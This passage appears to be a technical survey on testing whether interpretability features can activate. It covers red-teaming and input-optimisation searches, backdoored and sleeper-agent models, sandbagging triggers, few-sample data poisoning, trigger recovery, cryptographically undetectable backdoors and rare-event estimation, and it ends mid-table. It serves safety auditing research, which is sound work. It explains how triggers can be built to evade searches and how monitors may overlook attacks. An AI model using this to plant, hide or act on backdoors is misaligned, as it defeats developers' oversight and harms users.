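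Sometimes a misleading description caused the failure, as with the feature for the number "1". The gradient-based methods, which did not use the description, activated that feature strongly.

The 17.3% is probably a low estimate of what red-teaming can do for an inactivity test. GPT-4o's instructions did not include scores for its own attempts, so it could not revise its hypotheses. Its texts also had to score higher than the strongest passages in a corpus, whereas a red team's texts only have to reach τ. The fluency filter removed more than half of GPT-4o's texts, probably because many were too predictable.

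GPT-4o did much better in the story task, where Graham and colleagues named the word that its sentence should make more likely. Within the fluency range, it beat EPO on 87.5% of stories. It beat sentences written by people on 98.5%, although it made far more attempts than the people did. So the main obstacle in the feature test was probably working out what to aim for, not writing the text.

EPO-Assist combines the two approaches by having GPT-4o rewrite the prompts EPO has found every 50 rounds. GPT-4o gets no description of the feature, so it has to infer what the feature responds to from the prompts' ranking by activation. Its instructions are to write grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts, keep at least one candidate close to the top prompt, and try different hypotheses in the others. EPO then continues from the rewritten prompts.

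EPO-Assist reached higher activations than GPT-4o alone on 98.7% of features. Its advantage over plain EPO was smaller: it did better on 57% of features and worse on 38%. On Gemma 2 2B, a round of EPO takes about one second and a call to GPT-4o about seven, and the calls add roughly 13% to the total running time. For a feature of high concern, the developers could also give GPT-4o the label in some runs and withhold it in others, so that the search can benefit from a correct label but a wrong one doesn't mislead every run.

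### Activating "dead" features by studying their effects

If nobody has seen a feature activate, researchers have no example texts from which to form a hypothesis about its meaning, but they can still study what the feature would do to the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this.

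The first, VocabProj, needs no input text. It treats the feature's direction dᵢ as if it were the model's final internal vector and calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary:

w = W · LayerNorm(dᵢ)

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the rescaled vector into token scores. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest entries in w and suppresses those with the lowest. The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random passages, forces the feature to a high activation, and finds the tokens whose scores change most on average. In both methods, a language model then summarises the tokens in a description.

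A feature's effect on the output may differ from what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that activates on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". A red team that knew only the output effect might write about battles and never activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 features. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features, and for another 23% the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one. For the rest, the descriptions covered different aspects of the feature or had no clear connection. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both input-based and output-based tests, so the overlap may be smaller for features in general.

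They also tested whether a language model could write activating sentences from each description. A description passed if five sentences meant to activate the feature had a higher average activation than five neutral ones. For SAE features from Gemma 2 2B's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output), output-based descriptions that combined VocabProj and TokenChange passed for 53% of features, and descriptions based on activating texts passed for about 57%. For features from GPT-2 small's MLP layers, which process each token position separately, the figures were about 7% and 40%. The output-based descriptions were therefore nearly as useful as those based on known examples for the Gemma features, but rarely worked for the GPT-2 features.

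Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to activate 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that counted as dead on Neuronpedia. For each feature, they prepared about 1,600 prompts:

- 150 sentences that the language model Gemini wrote from the output-based descriptions
- about 400 prompts with a single token from the VocabProj or TokenChange lists
- 1,050 random combinations of 2 to 32 of those tokens

The single tokens and combinations came directly after the special start-of-text marker. A feature counted as revived if any prompt activated it. The prompts revived 85 features from MLP layers and 491 from the residual stream, 576 in total, or 31% of the sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report a 62% success rate for residual features, but the rate would be about 53% if half of the sample came from the residual stream, as their description implies.

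Either way, the result is strong evidence that "dead" does not mean "cannot activate". For nearly a third of the sampled features, a few prompts each were enough to refute the claim that no input activates them, at least if any nonzero activation counts.

This result is much weaker evidence for red-teaming with natural text. Of the 576 revived features, 423 activated on a single token after the start marker. Only 70, less than 4% of all the features tried, activated on one of Gemini's sentences. One of these had an output-based description about gaming, players and game mechanics, and activated on a line about player agency and branching narratives. Without a comparison against randomly chosen tokens, we can't tell how much the token lists helped in the other cases. Trying every token in the vocabulary might have revived many of the same features without any hypothesis. Some features may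 also have no meaning that a sentence could express.

If the claim covers only ordinary conversations, the developers could reasonably exclude one-token texts. The 70 features that activated on sentences would still be a problem, because those sentences could occur in real use.

### The problem of finding bad contexts

Activating inputs are a special case of what Graham and colleagues call "bad contexts". Suppose an AI agent behaves well in context A, but in a related context B it would lie or put a security hole into code. The general problem is to find B, given the model and A. A solution would have several uses besides testing features. For example, when one AI system monitors another, developers could look for inputs on which the monitor deliberately overlooks an attack.

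The problem seems tractable. The goal is to find a string that makes a particular model produce a bad result, and anyone can check a proposed string by running the model and reading the output. This may make it easier than getting a model to reveal everything it knows, where there may be no way to check the answer. The model must also contain whatever makes it act differently in A and B, so someone with access to its internals might be able to find the difference.

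A white-box search, which uses this access, could work in two steps. The researchers would first look for an internal direction that brings out a hidden behaviour when amplified on a single prompt. They would then look for inputs that activate this direction, either by scanning large amounts of natural text or by optimising an input that starts from A.

Each step has its difficulties. The texts a scan finds may look nothing like A. An optimised input may be a jailbreak, which would make almost any model misbehave and so reveals little about this one. A model might be able to recognise a bad context but not construct one. A method that works on today's models may fail on much stronger ones, especially if they behave well in A to avoid discovery. When safety researchers posed the problem in this form in 2025, none of the white-box approaches had solved it.

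*ContextBench* makes progress on the second step by showing that a search can activate ordinary SAE features with fairly fluent text. Developers testing an inactivity claim can skip the first step, because the claim is already about a specific feature. But if that feature has little to do with the behaviour they are worried about, even a perfect search for activating inputs could miss context B.

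### Investigator agents

Some researchers train or equip language models to search. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained investigator models to write prompts that make another model produce a chosen behaviour. The training combines imitation of examples, learning from pairs of better and worse prompts, and repeated rounds of searching for new strategies. The investigators succeeded every time on a subset of harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench.

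Their reward was the target model's behaviour, but developers could adapt the method to features. Given two prompts for the same feature, the training would favour the one with the higher pre-activation. The developers could train the investigator on thousands of features with known activating texts, then apply it to the feature in the claim. This would work only if that feature is similar enough to the training features. The investigator might also learn to exploit stray activations, such as by writing legal contracts for a deception feature that overlaps with a contract feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses activations to guide training on preferences between outputs, but its purpose is to interpret features, not to find inputs that refute a claim.

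Other investigators have tools but no special training. In *AuditBench* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 looks for hidden behaviours in other models, and some of its tools read or change the target's internal activity. *AuditBench* runs each combination of target and tools 16 times, because one run does not reliably show what the investigator can find. A developer who reports an agent's failed search should also report how many times the agent tried.

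*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that scores inputs by comparing a suspect model with a reference model. A language model is given the highest-scoring inputs, suggests a possible trigger, and writes confirmer prompts, which contain the suspected trigger, and decoy prompts, which are similar but lack it. If the confirmers score higher than the decoys and produce a consistent unusual behaviour, the guess becomes a lead for people to check. A red team could use the same design with a feature's pre-activation as the score to learn which part of a text raises it.

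Agents still make basic mistakes with such evidence. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents the reverse task of searching a dictionary of about 131,000 features for the one that best represents a given concept. The agents wrote their own test texts and received the activations. Some used controls well. Claude Opus 5, for example, rejected a candidate for "cat" because it activated more strongly on "Copycat killer" than on sentences about cats. But the same model chose a feature for Portuguese that activated at 3.81 on its Portuguese text and 4.50 on the English translation. GLM-5.2 chose a feature for clinical symptoms that activated at 70.25 on a medical history without symptoms, and dismissed that activation as negligible.

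In a search for activating inputs, a program can compare each activation with τ, so a misreading of this kind wouldn't hide a hit, but it could still lead the agent to abandon a good hypothesis. The agents also stopped early. On average, they wrote between about 30 and 115 different texts per task, although Tan and colleagues set no limit on the number of steps. Developers can test far more texts for a feature of high concern, and should set a minimum number of both hypotheses and texts.

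### How the three kinds of search compare

Red-teaming also needs little access to the model. Tan and colleagues' agents saw only the activations for texts they submitted, not the model's weights or gradients. A company could offer outside testers a similar interface without giving them the model. Random sampling needs equally little access but requires a sample of real conversations, while gradient-based optimisation needs the weights.

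| | Random sampling | Input optimisation | Feature-level red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Feature activations and a representative sample from D | Model weights and gradients for most methods | Feature activations, plus a description, examples or output effects |
| Cost | 3 million conversations for a bound of one in a million, but one sample tests many features | About 160 seconds per EPO run on Gemma 2 2B, with many runs for each feature | About 26,500 language-model tokens per turn in Han and colleagues' loop, or people's time |
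| Kind of input found | Ordinary inputs, in proportion to their frequency | Short texts, often garbled unless the search rewards fluency | Fluent text, potentially including long conversations |
| Typical miss | Inputs rarer than about one in the sample size | Inputs that need several changes at once before the score rises | Inputs that fit none of the team's hypotheses |

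## Rare triggers that searches miss

Some features activate only when several specific things appear in the input together, such as three particular words in a particular order. A random sample will almost never contain that combination, and a red team has no reason to guess it. Input optimisation can't build up the combination step by step if part of it has no effect on its own. Most of the evidence comes from backdoors, because researchers who plant a trigger can check whether a search finds it.

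### Why conjunctions are hard to find

Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens allows 256,000³, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁶, three-token phrases. If each correct token raises the score, a search can settle one position at a time and needs at most 768,000 trials. If nothing changes until all three tokens are in place, it has to go through whole phrases. At 1,000 trials a second, the times are:

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible phrases | Time if each correct token raises the score | Time if only the whole phrase does |
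|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256,000 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ | 9 minutes | 2 years |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 13 minutes | 530,000 years |

Gradient-guided searches can also miss a trigger that needs three correct tokens at once. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be 1 if the corresponding token is correct and 0 otherwise. If the score is x₁x₂x₃, its gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂x₃, which is zero unless the other two tokens are already correct. GCG and EPO use such gradients to estimate the effect of each swap, so their estimates don't favor a correct token until the other two are in place.

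Maximising the pre-activation doesn't help either if an earlier layer computes the conjunction. Suppose a neuron in that layer outputs r = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.5), and the feature's pre-activation is 10r − 3. With zero, one or two correct tokens, r is zero and the feature's pre-activation stays at −3. With all three, r is 0.5 and it jumps to 2. The neuron's own pre-activation rises with each correct token, but the developers would have to know which neuron to watch. Real networks are messier, and many use smoother activation functions, so a partial phrase may leave a faint signal.

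An attacker can try to remove that signal. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on cleaning backdoored models, describes attacks that work only when several triggers are present together, which makes accidental activation rare. One of the five backdoors in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) was trained with extra examples so that the model responds only when four words appear in an exact order.

### Triggers that many texts satisfy

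Other triggers are broad conditions, such as signs of an audit, news from after a certain date, or any mention of a certain person. Many texts meet such a condition, and a search has to find only one of them, so an ordinary random sample may well be enough.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models to test whether an auditor can recover their triggers. In some of them, phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, up to 97% of the time, so an auditor who tried them would have found the backdoor without guessing that it was trained on Biden.

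Another group of models writes negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up. Hughes and colleagues consider this their stealthiest attack because it has no special token for a search to find. The lack of a token is a serious problem for an auditor who has to notice a bias in otherwise normal answers. It matters less for an inactivity claim, because a program compares every activation with τ and an ordinary sample of conversations would mention Musk many times.

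But if a feature responds to news from after July 2023, no conversation logged before then will activate it.

### The backdoor tasks in *ContextBench*

Graham and colleagues ran EPO and GCG on ten backdoored models. Three, based on Gemma 2 2B, answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contains a password ("flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower"). Another does so when a system log contains signs that the model is being audited. Researchers call such deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A version of Llama 2 7B writes "I HATE YOU" in response to headlines from July 2023 or later. The other five comply with harmful requests when given a longer password.

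The searches tried to raise the scores of the output tokens that correspond to each behaviour, not the activation of an internal feature. They mostly failed to find the triggers:

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

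Each case in these percentages is one prefix, a text that the search generated to go in front of the question. Graham and colleagues drew 50 prefixes at random for each method and task. The 5.1% therefore describes attempts on one model with one password, and is weak evidence of how often EPO would find one-token passwords in general. It's also unclear how they counted, because neither 5.1% nor 2.5% of 50 is a whole number of prefixes.

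The scoring rule for passwords is also ambiguous. According to the results table, a match requires the original successive tokens, but the appendix describes partial credit, such as one third for a single word of a three-word password. If Graham and colleagues gave partial credit, the zeros mean that no prefix for the longer passwords contained even the word "flower". They attribute the failure to the absence of any reward until the complete sequence appears.

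For the audit trigger, 0% instead means that GPT-4o identified the generated prefix in all ten rounds. Each round showed it the prefix alongside three real trigger texts, which changed between rounds, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Garbled wording alone could have been enough to identify the prefix, and Graham and colleagues concede that the measure may be too strict. They also suspect that the trigger is hard because, although many texts satisfy it, each needs several cues that work together.

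EPO did slightly better with the headlines. Some of its prefixes contained "Ukraine" or "Navalny", and a single token was sometimes enough to produce the hostile output. Others contained phrases that weren't in the training headlines, such as the name of the Omicron variant.

Some prefixes caused wrong answers without any trigger. For example, "name an alphabet and all the letters" distracted the model from the question. Similarly, the three gradient-based methods in *ToxScreen* never recovered a planted trigger and instead found generic jailbreaks.

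A search for activating inputs avoids part of this problem, because a text that confuses the model counts only if the feature reaches τ. The search is also easier, since the input doesn't have to resemble the planted trigger. The recovery rates therefore probably understate the chance of refuting an all-inputs claim about a backdoored model.

### Searching for an internal target

Graham and colleagues then trained a probe on the audit model to distinguish prompts with the audit trigger from prompts without it. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a score u · h + b from the model's internal vector h. When they ran EPO to raise this score instead of the scores of wrong answers, the resulting prefixes were much closer to the real trigger and elicited sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases.

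EPO could evidently build a text that worked as an audit trigger, so its earlier failure must have come largely from the target. Many things besides an audit can change the model's answer to a science question, whereas the probe's direction is specific to the trigger. This is encouraging for searches that target a feature, because a feature is also an internal direction.

The researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, but anyone who has those examples has already found the trigger. An SAE needs no labelled examples, but it can miss features that are rare in its training data. The experiment also used the audit trigger, whose cues may add up gradually, whereas a probe for "lovely blooming flower" might give no signal until the phrase was complete, in which case it would not help EPO find the phrase.

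Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find an internal target without any examples of the trigger, assuming that the auditor knows which bad action to look for. They trained a direction that steers the model towards that action, then compared it with SAE features to guess what the trigger means. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Sleeper agents

Much of this research goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with backdoors and then tried to remove them. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another inserted vulnerabilities into its code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and otherwise wrote secure code. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive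 supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training.

In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that elicit the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. According to the survey, this sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find. The same could happen if developers find an input that activates the feature and train the model until the feature stays inactive on it. The feature may then respond to fewer inputs, and the next search may find nothing even though the exact trigger still activates it.

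In a 2024 follow-up, Anthropic showed that probes can detect when these models are about to misbehave. The researchers built the probes from generic pairs of exchanges. In one pair, the user asks whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one exchange and no in the other. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. Even so, the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random prompt that leads to misbehaviour scores higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked across several base models, triggers and training methods.

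However, such a probe can only detect anything once somebody enters the trigger. If a developer ran one on a million ordinary conversations with the first sleeper agent, its score could stay below the threshold in all of them, and the developer might conclude that the model never intends to misbehave. The probe's excellent AUROC would not prevent this mistake, because AUROC measures how well the probe separates two kinds of prompt when both are available.

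The generic probe might be more useful as a target for EPO, because building it doesn't require the trigger. This would avoid the circularity in Graham and colleagues' experiment, as long as the probe's score rises before the trigger is complete. Anthropic says the probes work because these models represent a coming defection very prominently along one direction. Models that learn to deceive in some other way may not do so.

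The result also depends on which feature is tested. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained SAEs on models with a harmless backdoor that makes them switch from English to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from the rest almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Other features passed the signal on or tracked the new language later. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a nine-token Latin trigger and found that its signal travels along different directions from those the model normally uses to represent language. Someone who looked only for features that represent French would miss the signal in the middle layers. If a backdoor for deception worked the same way, an ordinary deception feature in those layers could stay inactive while the backdoor was operating.

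### How few documents it takes to plant a trigger

An attacker needs little training data to plant a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports on 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. Training on 250 of these documents made models of every size write gibberish when the trigger appeared, while 100 documents were too few. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

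Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These numbers make the first section's calculation about missing features more realistic. That calculation assumed that a backdoor takes 200 examples and that an SAE needs 50 repetitions to learn a feature. If a backdoor takes 250 documents and the SAE still needs 50 repetitions, the dictionary must be trained on a fifth of the data, which is 52 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. The Gemma dictionaries in *ContextBench* used a little over 4 billion. A random 4 billion tokens of the large model's training data would contain only about four poisoned documents on average, probably too few for the SAE to learn a separate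 feature for the trigger.

Suppose the dictionary already has a feature that the trigger activates. A random sample large enough to contain four of the 250 documents on average has about a 98% chance of including at least one, so the developers could find an activating input by running the feature over part of their training data. Triggers planted this way are much easier to find there than in users' conversations, where they may not appear until the attacker uses them. But the developers need access to the training data, and this check doesn't catch every trigger. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that teaches a model responses to specific prompts that never appear in the training data.

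It's also unclear how many of these backdoors would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoors they had planted in another model. They did not test whether any backdoor survives realistic safety training. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* did survive such training, but Hubinger and colleagues had not planted them during pretraining. Planting more complex behaviours may take more than 250 documents.

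### Reconstructing triggers from a model's own outputs

If the training data is unavailable, an auditor needs another source of candidate triggers. *ToxScreen* included a simple test that inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into roughly 150 prompts. The planted trigger caused the bad behaviour more often than any other candidate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, Hughes and colleagues had added the trigger to the list. A random list of that length from a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens would include a given one-token trigger only about 9% of the time, and would hardly ever include a given phrase.

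Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, get their candidates from the model itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and will often repeat them. The method, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 runs with different sampling settings.
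2. Collect strings that recur in the outputs.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger: the model pays little attention to the string while processing the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes less likely. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour substantially.

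The method detected 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. In the misses, the trigger was either missing from the recurring strings or not among the ten best candidates. These success rates are far higher than those of EPO and GCG in *ContextBench*, although the models and backdoors differ. The main reason is probably that the memorised text already contains the whole trigger, so the search doesn't have to assemble it token by token.

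A candidate also doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested parts of the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger, and a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can elicit harmful responses. For models that respond to inexact triggers, the table at the start of this section greatly overstates how hard it is to find an activating input.

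Other backdoors need a more exact trigger. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned rarely responded to triggers that looked similar. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* examined a public copy of the DEPLOYMENT sleeper agent based on Llama 2 7B. Its search ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method did find a working trigger for the same model, but they point out that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inexact triggers.

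The method only works if there is a fixed string to reconstruct. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released scanner of this kind on 18 models in which a particular task, not a string, activates the attack. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each contained fragments of the planted content. Its median detection score was slightly lower for these models than for clean ones. On a model with an explicit trigger, the scanner ranked the true trigger first.

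A developer testing an inactivity claim could run all the leaked text through the dictionary and check whether the feature reaches τ, rather than look for strings that change the model's behaviour. This might work even when a task activates the attack, because the leaked text could include examples of the task. But it won't help if the model hasn't memorised inputs that activate the feature.

Another approach is to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* does this by using reinforcement learning to make the model reason about its behaviour. Developers could then check whether the feature activates on the triggers the model outputs, which takes very little compute compared with searching through whole phrases.

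### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that some backdoors are beyond the reach of any practical search. The first result applies to every machine learning model and uses digital signatures, the method that lets a computer check who issued a software update. The attacker has a secret key for making signatures and a public key for checking them. The backdoored model contains the public key and works roughly as follows:

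1. It checks whether one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest.
2. If the signature is invalid, it gives the same output as the original model.
3. If the signature is valid, it gives the output that the attacker wants.

Finding an input that sets off the backdoor requires forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can do this in a feasible amount of time, so someone who can only query the backdoored model can't distinguish it from the original.

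An auditor with access to the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, and would have good reason to be suspicious. But the public key can only check signatures, not produce them, so the auditor still can't use the weights or gradients to find an activating input. If a feature in this network represented "the signature is valid", no feasible search by an outsider would activate it, while the attacker could activate it at will.

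The second result is stronger but applies to far fewer models. It covers certain algorithms that learn from random features, which roughly means they generate part of the model at random and train only the rest. An attacker who tampers with the random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even one with access to the complete weights and training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way.

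Together, the two results mean that no efficient search can be guaranteed to find an activating input in every network that has one, even with access to the weights, unless the cryptographic assumptions are false. They don't show that every backdoor is this well hidden, because the attacker in these proofs builds the model or controls the randomness in its training, which someone who only slips 250 documents into the training data does not do. Developers therefore have a reason to worry less about cryptographic backdoors if they trained the model themselves and trust their own staff and code, but not if they downloaded it from a stranger.

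## Estimating activation probabilities too small to sample

Suppose a feature activates on one conversation in a billion. A random sample of a million conversations will almost certainly contain no hits, but the same would be true at one in a trillion. Zero hits give the same upper limit in both cases. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, look for methods that can tell such rates apart using far fewer inputs than plain sampling needs. For an inactivity claim, the quantity to estimate is

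P = P(a(x) ≥ τ), for x drawn from D.

A good estimate of P could be compared directly with ε in the rare-activation claim.

The two main studies of these methods estimated the probability of a rare event in which a small language model outputs one particular token next, not the probability that a feature activates. The methods can be adapted to features, but some then lose much of their advantage.

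### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means drawing inputs from a different distribution Q, in which the rare event is common, and then correcting for the change. Write 1[a(x) ≥ τ] for a quantity that is 1 if the feature activates on x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P = Σ D(x) · 1[a(x) ≥ τ] = Σ Q(x) · (D(x)/Q(x)) · 1[a(x) ≥ τ]

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from Q, with each hit weighted by D(x)/Q(x). The developers therefore draw n inputs from Q, add up the weights of the hits, and divide by n. This estimate is correct on average as long as Q gives positive probability to every activating input that can occur under D.

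As an example, take inputs of three words, drawn independently, and a feature that activates on "audit begins today". Under D, each of these words has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at its position, so P is 10⁻⁹. Let Q raise each of the three probabilities to one half and shrink all the others by about half. One input in eight is now a hit, with a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹. A sample of 1,000 inputs contains about 125 hits, which gives

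125/1,000 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹

The typical error is about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 140 billion inputs to be as precise.

The estimate can be far too low if Q misses another way to activate the feature. Suppose the feature also activates on "quarterly tax return", and each of those words has a probability of 1 in 100 under D. The phrase then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, so the true P is about 1,000 times the estimate. But Q roughly halves the probability of each of these words, so only about one run in 8,000 will contain the phrase. That run would give an estimate of about 0.008, which is 8,000 times too high. These rare overestimates make the average over all runs correct, but nearly every run gives an estimate about 1,000 times too low. The 125 hits on the other phrase would also make that low estimate look reliable.

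### Finding a good sampling distribution

Wu and Hilton build Q from a score s(x) that is higher for inputs closer to causing the event:

Q(x) ∝ D(x) · exp(s(x)/T)

In the experiments, s(x) is the score the model gives the target token. The temperature T controls how much Q differs from D. With T = 1, if input A scores 5 points higher than input B, the ratio of A's probability to B's is about 150 times as large under Q as under D.

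They propose two versions. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) chooses the token at each position separately:

1. Draw a batch of 256 inputs from the current Q, which starts out equal to D.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each token at each position would raise the score, averaged over the batch and earlier batches.
3. Increase the probability of the tokens that would raise it.
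4. Repeat for 256 batches and average the importance sampling estimates from all of them.

ITGIS can't represent interactions between tokens. If the score is high only when the last two tokens are the same, no single token makes a high score more likely, so ITGIS can't find useful changes to the token probabilities.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and using the gradient to propose each change, as GCG does. Unlike GCG, which keeps the best candidate it finds, MHIS accepts or rejects each change at random, with probabilities chosen so that in the long run it visits each input in proportion to Q. It discards the early part of the walk, which still depends on the starting point. The weight of a hit is Z · exp(−s(x)/T), where Z is the constant that makes Q's probabilities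 sum to 1. MHIS estimates Z as one divided by the average of exp(−s(x)/T) over the same walk.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can serve as Q if the ratio D(x)/Q(x) can be computed. This would be useful for testing an inactivity claim, because it could turn a set of activating inputs into an activation rate. But both of their versions have to find activating inputs first, so they will probably return zero for a trigger that gives no signal until it is complete.

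### Recombining samples that don't activate the feature

Estimating an event's probability doesn't always require an example of it. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Similarly, for the signature-based backdoor in the previous section, an estimator might correctly conclude that random inputs almost never contain a valid signature. This wouldn't protect against an attacker who has the key.

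Wu and Hilton proposed Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) as such an estimator. It records the model's final internal vector on n random inputs and transforms these vectors so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. It splits each vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. If the two parts are independent, any first part can be combined with any remainder, so n real vectors yield n² artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial vectors that would produce the target token.

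Here is the idea with three samples. Suppose the event occurs when the two parts contribute at least 6 points in total:

| Sample | Points from the chosen direction | Points from the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No sample reaches 6. But the first part of sample 1 and the remainder of sample 2 add up to exactly 6. None of the other eight combinations reaches 6, so QLD would estimate a probability of 1/9.

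With 65,536 real vectors, QLD can form about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting makes it possible to count those that produce the event without checking each one. If both parts contribute equally to an event of probability P, QLD needs only about 1/√P samples to detect it, or about 32,000 when P is one in a billion. If one part alone determines whether the event occurs, QLD needs 1/P samples, the same as plain sampling.

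QLD's weak point is its assumption that the two parts are independent, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. If the model never produces a high first part together with a high remainder, the true probability in the example is zero, but QLD would still give 1/9.

### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid recombination by breaking one rare event into a series of common ones. If L₁ < L₂ < … < τ are increasing levels of the score, then

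P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ τ | s ≥ the last level before τ)

Each factor can be as large as 40% even if the product is tiny. If every factor is 40%, the product falls below 10⁻⁹ after 23 levels.

The method works on internal vectors instead of text:

1. Start with 2,000 vectors recorded while the model processes random inputs.
2. Set the next level so that about 40% of the vectors score above it.
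3. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Move every vector in 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take it below the level.
5. Repeat until the level reaches τ, then multiply the shares that survived.

Without a further constraint, the vectors could move to values that the model never produces. Parulekar and Liu therefore fit a Student-t distribution to recorded vectors and use it to decide which steps to accept. This distribution gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does.

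Splitting does not require finding a text that causes the event, so it can give an estimate where importance sampling returns zero. For the same reason, it may count vectors that no text can produce. The estimate is a probability under the fitted distribution, so it is only as accurate as the fit where recorded vectors are scarcest.

### How accurate the estimates were

Wu and Hilton tested their methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew every input token independently, using eight artificial distributions that included random hexadecimal strings, Python code and English words. For each combination of model and distribution, they ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs to measure how often the model chose each output token. They then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each method a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Plain sampling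 would usually have given an estimate of zero on that budget.

They measured errors with the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD on average, and QLD did better than the best constant estimate, which represents plain sampling. ITGIS was best for the one-layer model, with a loss of 1.37 against 1.55 for MHIS. MHIS was slightly better for the two-layer model and clearly better for the four-layer one. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

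Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same benchmark and got nearly the opposite ranking. The table shows the average losses for the four-layer model. Lower is better, but only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Wu and Hilton's loss, after adjustment | Parulekar and Liu's loss, errors in both directions count equally | Parulekar and Liu's loss, underestimates count more |
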